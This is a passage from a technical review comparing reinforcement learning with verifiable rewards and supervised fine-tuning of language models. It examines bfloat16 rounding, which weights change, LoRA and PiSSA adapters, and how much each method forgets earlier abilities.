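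Zhu and colleagues made the most careful count of changed weights over whole runs. They objected to the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used, because it can miss real changes in small weights. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart below about 0.002 in magnitude, and more than 5% of the weights in each of the five models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured are that small.

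Zhu and colleagues made the tolerance relative. They call a weight unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are its values before and after training. Two different bfloat16 numbers always differ by at least about 0.39% of the larger one, so a weight passes this test only if its stored bits are identical. They applied it to 12 models trained with RLVR and three trained with SFT, most of them public releases. This is a selection:

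| Starting model | Trained model | Method | Weights unchanged over the whole stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | NV-ProRL-v2 | REINFORCE++ | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 0.6% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Klear-Reasoner-8B | GRPO | 69.5% |
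| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-think-SFT | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | GRPO | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | UloRL-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

REINFORCE++ is another on-policy policy-gradient method. Across all 15 models, RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The two lowest RLVR figures are for the NV-ProRL models, which were trained for an unusually long time.

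The lower end of the RLVR range is well below the 68.5% in the earlier paper, and Zhu and colleagues take this gap as a reason to use their method. But much of the gap probably comes from differences between the models, because the stricter count by Mukherjee and colleagues, which catches nearly every bfloat16 change, still gave 52.5% to 87.6%.

In the Qwen3-14B pair, the most informative part of the table, both methods started from the same base model, unlike in the comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues. According to Zhu and colleagues, both models trained on mathematics and reached matched performance on it. SFT still changed more than 81% of the weights, while GRPO changed less than 32%. The gap is therefore not merely a difference between early and late stages of a pipeline, but it could still be due to a difference in learning rate, which the table does not list.

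### Is rounding the whole explanation?

Miahi and Belilovsky think that rounding and small learning rates are enough to explain the sparsity. Reinforcement learning needs small steps to stay stable, and most of these steps are too small to move a weight out of its bfloat16 rounding interval. This explanation requires no special feature of the task or the model beyond weights of the usual size.

Zhu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning consistently changes some weights more than others, in a way that depends on the starting model, and that rounding makes this pattern visible by removing the small changes and leaving the large ones. They point out that their training software keeps the optimizer's records and accumulates gradients in float32, so precision alone cannot explain why so many weights end up with their old values. Small updates that kept pushing a weight the same way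 would eventually add up to a visible change.

This argument is sound, but it proves less than intended. The standard run on the 1.5-billion-weight model had 320 steps of four updates each, or 1,280 updates, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Take a weight of 0.01 again and assume that every update moves it by the full learning rate. If all the updates went the same way, the weight would travel 0.00128, about 40 times the distance needed to change its stored value. If each update went up or down at random, the weight would typically end up about $\sqrt{1280} \approx 36$ times the learning rate from where it began. That distance, 0.000036, is barely more than the 0.00003 needed, and about 60% of such weights would finish the run with the same stored value.

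A real gradient is neither perfectly steady nor pure noise, so this is only a rough guide, but it does show that noise and rounding together can leave more than half of the weights unchanged over a whole run, even if training favors no particular weights. The float32 records do establish that most weights got no strong, persistent push in one direction.

Using float32 or a high learning rate removes the effect of rounding, but these tests also cannot distinguish between the explanations. The sparsity would vanish in either test if rounding caused all of it, but also if reinforcement learning changed some weights much more than others, because the smaller changes would still not be zero.

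Zhu and colleagues' evidence for a real preference therefore comes from which weights change. Separate runs from the same starting model, on different data, changed the same weights more often than chance would predict. As with the overlap that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, small weights alone might explain some of this, and Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were over-represented among those that changed.

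The float32 master copies would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could group weights by their starting size and check whether the same positions in each group consistently move further than the others across separate runs. If they do, the preference for those positions exists before any rounding. If the differences are no larger than noise would produce, rounding and small steps are enough to explain the sparsity.

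### Would SFT at the same learning rate look as sparse?

If rounding explains the sparsity, a single SFT step at a learning rate of 0.000003 should leave roughly as many stored weights unchanged as a GRPO step does, provided that the gradients are about equally noisy. This is because the threshold of $256\eta$ depends on the size of the weight and the learning rate, not on where the training answers came from.

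Over a whole run the prediction is less clear. SFT often goes through a fixed set of answers several times, so its gradients may keep pushing a weight in the same direction. GRPO samples new answers each round, and their advantages have both signs, so more of the pushes could cancel. If so, SFT would change more weights even with identical settings. That would be a real difference between the methods in how persistent the pushes are, but the share of unchanged weights would measure it only indirectly.

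The existing comparisons do not hold the learning rate fixed. Miahi and Belilovsky note that developers typically use smaller learning rates for reinforcement learning than for SFT, so the SFT models in the recount probably took larger steps. The rejection-sampling run by Mukherjee and colleagues can't answer the question either, because they did no matching run on outside answers.

A controlled test would train two copies of one model, one with GRPO and the other with SFT on answers from an outside source, using the same optimizer settings, number of updates and precision. Researchers would count unchanged bfloat16 weights after one step and at the end, and record how far each float32 weight had moved. If SFT left around two-thirds of the bfloat16 weights unchanged, as GRPO did for Qwen3-14B-Base, the learning rate would explain most of the sparsity gap in the published checkpoints.

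Even this test would cover only a limited range of learning rates, because reinforcement learning became unstable above about 0.000005 in the experiments by Miahi and Belilovsky. SFT at such a low rate might need many more updates to learn the task. Researchers would have to choose between giving both copies the same number of updates and training both to the same score, and the share of unchanged weights could differ considerably depending on that choice.

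## Where in the weight matrices do the changes fall?

Rounding can explain why few stored weights change, but Zhu and colleagues think it cannot explain which ones do. They think the structure of the pretrained weight matrices steers reinforcement learning towards some weights rather than others. They tested this by comparing separate runs, scrambling individual layers and freezing parts of the network. The pattern they found is real, but the sizes of the weights may explain more of it than they suggest.

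### A theory in three parts

Zhu and colleagues describe three "gates" that every update passes through:

1. **KL limit:** each training step can change the model's answers only a little, which limits how far the weights can move.
2. **Steering:** the structure of the pretrained matrices turns this limited movement away from the directions on which the model's answers depend most.
3. **Rounding:** bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so the steering shows up as sparsity.

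Hu and colleagues use the theory to explain their weight-transfer results, and *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends it to on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher while training on its own answers.

To derive the KL limit, Zhu and colleagues define a target by reweighting the current model so that high-reward answers become more likely and the others less likely. They prove that a small step towards this target moves the model at most about as far, in KL divergence, as the target is from the current model. For the many training recipes without an explicit KL penalty, they assume that clipping keeps every token's probability within a narrow band around its old value. In practice, clipping only removes the incentive to leave the band, so a step can overshoot it.

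### From a limit on KL to a limit on weights

If a step changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta$, the KL divergence between the new model and the old one is approximately

$$D_{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's answer probabilities respond when the weights move in a given direction. Directions with a strong response have high curvature. Let $K$ be the largest KL divergence that a step can cause, and let $\mu$ be the weakest response in any direction that the step uses. Then $\Delta^\top F \Delta$ is at least $\mu\|\Delta\|^2$, and so

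$$\|\Delta\|_2 \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\|\Delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The bound requires a small step and log-probabilities that vary smoothly with the weights. It also requires $\mu$ to be greater than zero, which is the most demanding assumption, because some weight changes have no effect on any answer. If the step uses such a direction, $\mu$ is zero and there is no bound at all.

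Even when $\mu$ is positive, its size strongly affects how far the weights can move. With $K$ at 0.0001 nats, they can move by at most about 0.014 if $\mu$ is 1, and at most about 1.4 if $\mu$ is 0.0001. Zhu and colleagues do not estimate $\mu$, because measuring curvature directly in a large reasoning model takes too much compute.

The learning rate also limits the size of each step. If AdamW moved all 1.5 billion weights of the model in the standard run by the full learning rate of 0.000001, the norm of the change would be $0.000001 \times \sqrt{1.5 \times 10^9} \approx 0.039$. An SFT step at the same learning rate would have the same limit, so a small step may be unrelated to on-policy training. Both limits apply to single steps, which leaves open whether they add up to a limit on a whole run.

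### What singular values measure

A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The singular value decomposition splits this operation into independent channels:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Channel $i$ takes the component of the input along the direction $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along the direction $u_i$. The channels with the largest singular values are the principal directions, and they have the most influence on the matrix's output for a typical input.

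Standard theorems limit how much a small update can disturb these channels. If training adds $\Delta W$ to the matrix, no singular value can change by more than the largest singular value of $\Delta W$. The principal directions can also rotate, but the sine of the rotation angle is at most that value divided by the gap between the principal singular values and the rest. For example, if a matrix has singular values of 10 and 1 and the largest singular value of $\Delta W$ is 0.1, the matrix's singular values move by at most 0.1 and its principal direction turns by at most $0.1/9$ of a radian, or about 0.6 degrees.

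These theorems hold for any small change, whatever caused it. They explain why a small update leaves the principal directions roughly where they were, but not why it would avoid them. Zhu and colleagues argue that a KL limit favours low-curvature directions, and the weights can indeed move further in those directions for the same KL. But AdamW does not maximise movement for a given KL. It follows the gradient, and the policy gradient is a weighted sum of the same vectors whose spread defines $F$, so it tends to be larger where curvature is high. AdamW's scaling of each weight's step evens this out to an unknown extent. The claim that updates are steered away from the principal directions therefore needs experimental evidence.

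### Five runs from one model

For their first experiment, Zhu and colleagues used five public models that different developers had trained with RLVR. All five started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained with SFT.

The overlap between two runs is the number of weights that changed in both, divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the network's 13th block, the average overlap across pairs of runs was between 0.55 and 0.60 for each of the seven weight matrices. If each run had changed weights independently, it would have been between 0.37 and 0.47. A typical matrix had an overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.43 for independent changes.

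A chance overlap of 0.43 corresponds to two runs that each changed about 60% of the weights. At that rate, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, a clear but modest excess over the 60% expected by chance. The runs are also not fully independent, since two of the five are versions of the same model, NV-ProRL, and used the same data mixture.

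In the attention layers, the changes formed stripes, with whole rows of the query, key and value matrices and whole columns of the output matrix changing in most runs. In a separate run, the same peaks were visible after 240 updates and after 1,200. Similar stripes appeared in Llama and Mistral models. Random noise would not produce stripes, but rows of unusually small weights would. Zhu and colleagues do not compare the stripes with a map of weight sizes.

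### Singular values before and after training

Zhu and colleagues then compared singular values and principal directions before and after training in models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion weights. RLVR left the singular values nearly unchanged and hardly rotated the principal directions. SFT changed both much more, including in the matched Qwen3-14B pair.

However, the theorems above imply that a larger update can rotate the principal directions further, and SFT changed far more of the weights in these models. Showing that reinforcement learning specifically avoids changing the principal directions would require comparing the RLVR update with, for example, a random change of the same size. Without that control, the result mostly confirms that the RLVR updates were small.

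Singular values were also stable in models trained with DPO and SimPO, neither of which samples from the current model. Something else that these recipes share, such as a low learning rate, may be responsible for the stability.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct measurement and got a different result. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, they trained all the weights of the same 1.5-billion-weight model and found that the update was spread evenly over its singular directions, from the largest to the smallest. Each of the model's query matrices has 1,536 singular directions, so an even spread puts about 99% of the update outside the top 16. Most of the update is then "off the principals", in the words of Zhu and colleagues' title, but the same would be true of random noise.

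### Few changes on principal weights

Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its top few channels and defined the principal weights as the largest entries in this approximation. Earlier work on SFT found that disturbing these entries sharply reduces reasoning performance, so the team used them as a proxy for high curvature.

RLVR changed fewer principal weights and more small (low-magnitude) weights than chance would predict. Excluding the weights that were both principal and small made the overlap between the updates and the remaining principal weights fall much further, so most of the principal weights that changed were small.

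Rounding would also produce this pattern, since a stored bfloat16 weight changes only when its master copy has moved by roughly 1/256 of its size. The principal weights, which are large in the approximation, are usually large in the matrix itself, so they need larger updates before their stored values change. Even if training moved every weight by the same amount, stored changes would be less common among the principal weights.

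Miahi and Belilovsky could already predict from weight sizes roughly how many stored weights change in a step. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) makes a similar estimate with the measured distribution of AdamW's step sizes, using a formula that has no term for singular directions. For Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 0.000001, the estimate was 0.3% to 0.7% of stored weights, and the measured share was 0.4% to 0.5%.

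*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports similar results for models that control robots. At a learning rate of 0.000025, weight sizes alone implied that rounding would erase at least 83% of the updates, and it was measured to erase 96.7% to 99.7%. At a tenth of that rate, the implied minimum was 97.7%, and the measured share was 99.4% to 99.8%.

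These studies predict how many weights change but not which ones, so some steering toward particular weights is still possible. Comparing principal and non-principal weights of equal magnitude in float32 could detect it.

Rounding may help create the pattern of changes as well as reveal it. The model computes with the rounded weights, so each new gradient comes from a model in which mainly the small weights have moved. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that, at the low learning rates typical of RLVR, models learned more slowly in bfloat16 than in the finer FP16. Rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, closed the gap, so the changes that rounding hides affect the speed of learning.

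### Scrambling a layer without changing its function

One experiment altered the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its answers. In an attention layer, the value matrix writes into internal coordinates that the output matrix reads from. If we rotate both matrices by the same amount, the rotations cancel. We can also reorder the attention heads, the parallel units within the layer, if we reorder all four matrices consistently.

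Zhu and colleagues rotated layers 20 and 25 and shuffled the heads in layer 20. They then trained the altered model and compared the positions of its changed weights with those from a run on the original. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers, while in the other layers it stayed as high as it is between two ordinary runs.

They call this strong causal evidence that the geometry of the pretrained model is the source of the pattern. It does show that the pattern depends on the particular weights in a layer, not just on the layer's position or type. But rotation also changes the size of individual weights, because each new weight is a mixture of old ones, so a position that held a tiny weight may now hold a large one. If runs overlap because small weights register changes more easily, rotation would destroy the overlap just as thoroughly.

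The rotation does not change the singular values, the model's answers, or the way those answers respond to any equivalent change in the weights. It does change how this structure lines up with individual weights, and AdamW and rounding both act on individual weights. The experiment can't distinguish steering by geometry from an effect of size.

### Training only some of the weights

If the theory is right, freezing the principal weights should reduce accuracy slightly, and training only those weights should reduce it a lot. To test this, Zhu and colleagues used only the starting model to choose which weights to freeze, then ran RLVR on the 1.5-billion-weight model with each choice. The scores are average accuracies on four sets of mathematics problems.

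| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small only | 58.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74.0% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random choice | 74.0% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The order of the results fits the theory. Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both points, and the KL divergence from the starting model also grew most slowly in that run. Training only the non-principal half of the weights did as well as training a random 74% of them.

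The gaps are small, though. After 500 steps, the recommended choice (non-principal or small weights) beat the random one by 1.5 points. Almost all of that came from AIME 2024, where the recommended choice scored 40.3% and the random one scored 34.7%. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is less than two problems. On the other three tests, the two runs were within half a point of each other.

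The principal-only run may still have learned a good deal. Zhu and colleagues do not list the starting model's scores, but Yin and colleagues tested the same model on the same four tests, with somewhat different sampling settings, and their figures average 48.9%. If the starting average was similar in Zhu and colleagues' setup, training only the principal weights achieved more than half of the gain from training all the weights.

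Rounding hinders that run too, because principal weights tend to be large. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight of 0.05 needs almost 200 full-size steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. Repeating the test in float32 would show whether principal weights are poorly suited to learning or only slow to register changes.

### How few directions does learning need?

LoRA, the form of fine-tuning that allows only low-rank updates, gives another view of the same question. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that the model uses

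$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $r$ is the rank, the number of directions available to the update, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. $B$ normally starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. They trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on two sets of mathematics problems and the Qwen3 8B base model on a larger, harder set. For each rank, they tried a range of learning rates and compared the best results. The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

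They had expected this from an estimate of how much information training provides. In policy-gradient training, each answer earns a single reward, which provides about one bit even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. Their MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which provided roughly 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times that number. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million answers, and they predict that a low-rank adapter could also reproduce its results.

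This is compatible with the nearly full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, since many of those directions may carry little more than noise.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the weights differently even when they score equally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices whose singular value decompositions have very different structures. We can therefore infer from the rank-1 result how much capacity the task needs, but not which directions a full update uses.

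Rank 1 is not always enough. Yin and colleagues found that a rank-1 LoRA adapter averaged 40.5% on six mathematics tests, the same as the starting model, while rank 16 reached 43.9% and full training 44.9%. The starting model already reasoned well, which left little room for improvement. They also trained every method at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the other rates they tried for LoRA were all lower, so their rank-1 adapter may have learned too slowly.

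*Structure Over Scale* (2026) looks at effective rank, which gives less weight to directions with tiny changes. In its experiments with already capable models, DoRA and QuanTA, two adapter designs that learned updates of higher effective rank, avoided the collapse seen in high-rank LoRA. The paper treats the link between effective rank and performance as a hypothesis.

### The case of PiSSA

PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that initializes its adapter from the principal directions of the pretrained matrix. It often learns faster than LoRA in SFT, but it should do badly in reinforcement learning if the updates there need to avoid those directions.

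Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA over 200 steps at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA had no clear advantage at any setting, and it often collapsed early at the higher learning rates. They present this as a correction to Thinking Machines, who they say expected gains from PiSSA, but the Thinking Machines report only lists PiSSA's performance as an open question.

Yin and colleagues saw a more severe failure, with PiSSA reaching 0.2% against 42.5% for ordinary LoRA. They also tested MiLoRA, which starts from the smallest singular directions and should therefore suit reinforcement learning if the theory is right. It also collapsed, to 18.0%. Their explanation is that MiLoRA's adapter starts so close to zero that the gradient soon pulls it back to the principal directions. If so, the gradient in reinforcement learning pushes the adapter towards the principal directions, although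 the theory predicts that it avoids them.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, found a simpler cause. One co-author, Hanqing Zhu, is also the first author of the three-part theory. PiSSA and MiLoRA both choose a set of directions and scale the starting adapter by the corresponding singular values. In PiSSA these values are large, so its first update is much bigger than it would be without the scaling. Zhang and colleagues built two new adapters that keep the chosen directions but drop the scaling and start $B$ at zero, as LoRA does. They trained LoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA and the two new adapters at rank 16, with several random seeds.

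| Adapter | Starting directions | Scaled by singular values | Average score on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Random | No | 62.4% (± 3.0) |
| PiSSA | Principal | Yes | 4.6% (± 3.3) |
| MiLoRA | Smallest | Yes | 51.7% (± 1.0) |
| LoRA-RLPO | Principal | No | 65.0% (± 0.6) |
| LoRA-RLMO | Smallest | No | 63.8% (± 1.6) |

The adapter that started from the principal directions without the scaling had the highest average. Its lead over LoRA is within the variation between LoRA runs, but it clearly did no worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning in the principal directions is "not inherently harmful" but more fragile. In a separate comparison, removing the scaling almost eliminated the instability when the adapter started from the smallest directions, but only delayed and weakened the collapse when it started from the principal ones.

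The fragility fits the idea that principal directions have high curvature, since a step along them changes the model's answers more than a step of the same size in other directions. But LoRA-RLPO kept $A$ close to the principal directions throughout training, and its KL divergence stayed as low as LoRA's. So reinforcement learning can work through the directions that the theory says it avoids if the steps are small enough, and PiSSA's collapse is better evidence that its steps were too large than that learning has to happen in other directions.

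## Does reinforcement learning forget less than supervised fine-tuning?

Researchers measure forgetting by testing a model on old tasks before and after training, because the number and position of changed weights cannot show whether it has lost any abilities. In most of these comparisons, reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, often by a wide margin. But the margin depends on how researchers run SFT, and some comparisons used different learning rates or starting models for the two methods.

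### Measuring forgetting

Researchers usually measure forgetting by the change in a model's score on benchmarks unrelated to the new task. That score can stay the same even if the model loses ten correct answers and gains ten others, so Harmon and colleagues counted losses and gains separately.

When a model learns several tasks in a row, researchers can also follow its score on each task after it has moved on to the next. Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, average the drop over all $T$ tasks:

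$$\text{FM} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(P_{T,i} - P_i^*\right)$$

Here $P_{T,i}$ is the model's score on task $i$ at the end of the whole sequence, and $P_i^*$ is its best score on that task at any point after training on it. A model that reached 90% on a task and finished at 80% has a drop of ten points. The measure misses any drop while the model trains on the task itself, and it favours methods that learn little, since they have little to lose.

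A score can also fall because the model now answers in a different format. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 SFT models with the models they started from. They trained three of these themselves to estimate nutrients from 40,000 English descriptions of meals. When an input had nothing to do with food, the models recognised this 98.8% of the time before training and 22.6% afterward. The trained models could answer a greeting such as "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate.

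Across all the tests of general capabilities, SFT lowered scores by an average of 33.2 points, but some of those tests measure form more than ability. One, for instance, checks whether the answer to a translated problem begins with the word for "answer" in the right language. For eight mathematics models, the score on this test fell from 90.6% to 50.2%, although a model that fails it may still solve the problem.

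Shenfeld and colleagues compared models' internal representations to test whether training had changed more than the format of their answers. They gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to an SFT model and a reinforcement learning model with similar accuracy on the new task, and checked whether each model still represented the same paragraphs as similar to one another. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the starting model, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT had therefore changed more than the format of the answers, though a change in internal representations doesn't necessarily mean the model lost abilities.

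### Comparing at equal performance

A model that has had no further training has forgotten nothing, so a low forgetting score is only informative if we also know how much the model learned. Suppose a starting model scores 65% on old tasks, and four training runs end like this:

| Run | New task | Old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 64% |
| B | 70% | 58% |
| C | 75% | 60% |
| D | 72% | 57% |

Run A did as well as run B on the new task and forgot less, and run C did better than run D on both measures, so B and D can be set aside. Neither A nor C beats the other, so both are on the Pareto frontier, the set of runs for which no other run does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. To compare two methods, researchers train many models with each, find each method's frontier, and compare how much old performance each method keeps at the same level of performance on the new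 task.

To build the SFT frontier on the language tasks, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate (five values), batch size (four), learning-rate schedule (two) and number of passes through the data (one or two), giving 80 possible combinations. For reinforcement learning, they varied only the learning rate (five values) and the number of updates per batch of samples (one or two), giving ten. For each method, they then kept the runs within two accuracy points of the frontier and fitted a smooth curve through them.

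Adding runs can improve a frontier but cannot worsen it. If the researchers ran every combination, the wider search gave SFT an advantage, which makes the result for reinforcement learning more convincing.

### Learning one new task

The language experiments started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and covered three new tasks: mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and tool use, in which the model must correctly call outside software. Both methods used the same prompts. The reward in reinforcement learning was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

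SFT also needs example answers. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues sampled up to 16 answers per problem from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and kept one that reached the correct result. They found a usable answer for 96% of the problems. For chemistry, they did the same with GPT-4o and found usable answers for the whole dataset.

They tested earlier abilities on six benchmarks:

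- HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage
- TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite common misconceptions
- MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects
- IFEval, which gives instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas
- WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to
- HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions

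Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a model's accuracy on the new task while barely changing its scores on earlier benchmarks. SFT also improved accuracy on the new task, but it substantially reduced earlier abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a steep fall on the old benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their earlier performance at modest levels of new-task accuracy, then lost it quickly as accuracy rose. The paper shows these results as curves and doesn't include a table of the drops.

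They also tested a robot model, OpenVLA 7B, in simulation. The new task was to pick up a can, and the old one was to open and close drawers. For SFT, another robot model supplied ten successful demonstrations for each of 100 starting positions of the can. For reinforcement learning, OpenVLA made five attempts per position in each round, with success or failure as the reward. Reinforcement learning again had the better trade-off between learning the new task and retaining the old one. The comparison is useful because both methods used the same range of training settings.

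Using a larger model did not prevent forgetting under SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the chemistry experiment with Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but all three sizes lost a good deal of earlier performance in reaching high accuracy in chemistry. These runs covered only SFT, so they don't show how the difference in forgetting between SFT and RL changes with model size.

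### Learning seven tasks in a row

Lai and colleagues ran a harder test, in which a model learns one task after another without revisiting earlier ones. They trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven sets of questions about images. The topics included school science, photographs taken by blind people, geometry, and pathology slides.

They compared SFT with GRPO and two other on-policy methods, RLOO and ReMax, which differ from GRPO mainly in the baseline they subtract from each reward. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other sampled answers, and ReMax subtracts the reward of the answer the model produces by always choosing the most likely next token. Nine-tenths of the GRPO reward was for a correct answer and one-tenth for the right format, with the reasoning written out before the answer. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they included a small KL penalty.

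The table gives the results, along with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not part of the training. Lai and colleagues ran MMLU-Pro twice, once prompting the model to reason first and once prompting it to answer directly.

| Method | Average over the seven tasks | Average drop from best score | MMLU-Pro, reasoning first | MMLU-Pro, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.5% | – | 47.5% | 40.0% |
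| SFT, tasks in sequence | 54.0% | 10.4 points | 30.6% | 30.1% |
| SFT, all tasks at once | 62.9% | – | 33.2% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 60.0% | 2.3 points | 48.3% | 42.2% |
| RLOO | 59.6% | 2.1 points | 45.1% | 39.7% |
| ReMax | 53.9% | 3.8 points | 35.4% | 41.0% |

The science questions came first in the sequence. By the end, the SFT model's score on them had fallen from 95.2% to 76.1%, while the GRPO model's had fallen only from 95.6% to 93.0%. GRPO's final average was also within three points of the average for a model trained with SFT on all seven tasks at once, which had no earlier tasks to forget.

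Shorter sequences of three tasks gave the same ranking. The average drop was 4.4 points for SFT and 0.4 for GRPO with a 3-billion-weight model, and 7.1 and 0.2 with an 8-billion-weight model. Reversing the order of the tasks made almost no difference to GRPO. Lai and colleagues also tried experience replay, a standard remedy that mixes old examples into the new training data. With a quarter of the data replayed, SFT's drop in the smaller model shrank to 2.8 points, which was still several times GRPO's.

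### Is the learning rate responsible?

Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning (RL). Under AdamW, this makes a typical SFT step about ten times as large as an RL step. They also ran each method once with a single setting, so the results are individual points, with no frontier to compare.

The difference in step size may have affected how much each model learned. On pathology slides, the sixth task, the starting model scored 21.8%. After the full sequence, the SFT model scored 62.2% and the GRPO model 41.3%, so SFT gained about twice as much. An SFT run with smaller steps could have gained half as much on pathology, still matched GRPO there, and perhaps forgotten less on other tasks. Without such runs, we can't tell how much of the gap in forgetting comes from the method.

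Their experiment on text alone is harder to explain this way. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school mathematics and medical exam questions, in both orders.

| Method | School mathematics, learned last | School mathematics, learned first | Medical questions, learned last | Medical questions, learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 82.4% | 71.3% | 58.2% | 49.6% |
| GRPO | 85.1% | 84.2% | 62.3% | 60.7% |

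SFT learned each task slightly less well than GRPO, yet it lost nine to eleven points on that task after training on the other, while GRPO lost one or two. SFT's greater forgetting therefore cannot be explained by its having learned more. The learning rate could still matter, because a rate that is too high for SFT might harm both learning and retention.

The sweeps by Shenfeld and colleagues are the best evidence that the learning rate doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. Their language experiments used rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning and from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT. The models trained with reinforcement learning kept their earlier abilities even though their learning rates were in the same range as those for SFT. Miahi and Belilovsky saw training become unstable above 0.000005, half the lowest of these rates, so the safe range evidently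 depends on the set-up.

However, no SFT run on the language tasks used a learning rate below 0.00001, so the sweep does not cover the gentlest forms of SFT. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, an ICLR paper on domain-specific fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues (2026) dispute the view that SFT generally harms a model's other abilities. The chemistry and tool-use curves are partly consistent with their position, since models trained with SFT kept some of their earlier performance when they scored lower on the new task.

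### The example answers matter too

SFT can forget much less with different example answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training objectives on the chemistry task to vary the source of the answers and the use of wrong answers separately. GRPO learns from the model's own right and wrong answers, while 1–0 Reinforce, a simpler variant with advantages of 1 and 0, learns only from the model's own right answers. Ordinary SFT uses right answers from outside, and SimPO uses both right and wrong answers from outside.

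The simpler variant had about the same trade-off as GRPO, and SimPO resembled ordinary SFT. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether training also penalised wrong ones. In a further test, SFT on answers written by a model that had already been through reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning itself. The SFT loss doesn't have to cause heavy forgetting, then, and much of the damage in the main comparison probably came from asking a small model to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. (Why the model's own answers are safer is a separate question, which involves the KL divergence from the starting model.)

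The MMLU-Pro scores in the table of seven tasks suggest a similar problem. Prompting the model to reason first raised its score by 7.5 points before training, but by only half a point after SFT. The SFT data probably contained short answers without reasoning. If so, SFT taught the model to skip a step that had been helping it. Skipping that step would then account for about seven of the 17 points the model lost with the reasoning prompt, and the other ten would have another cause.

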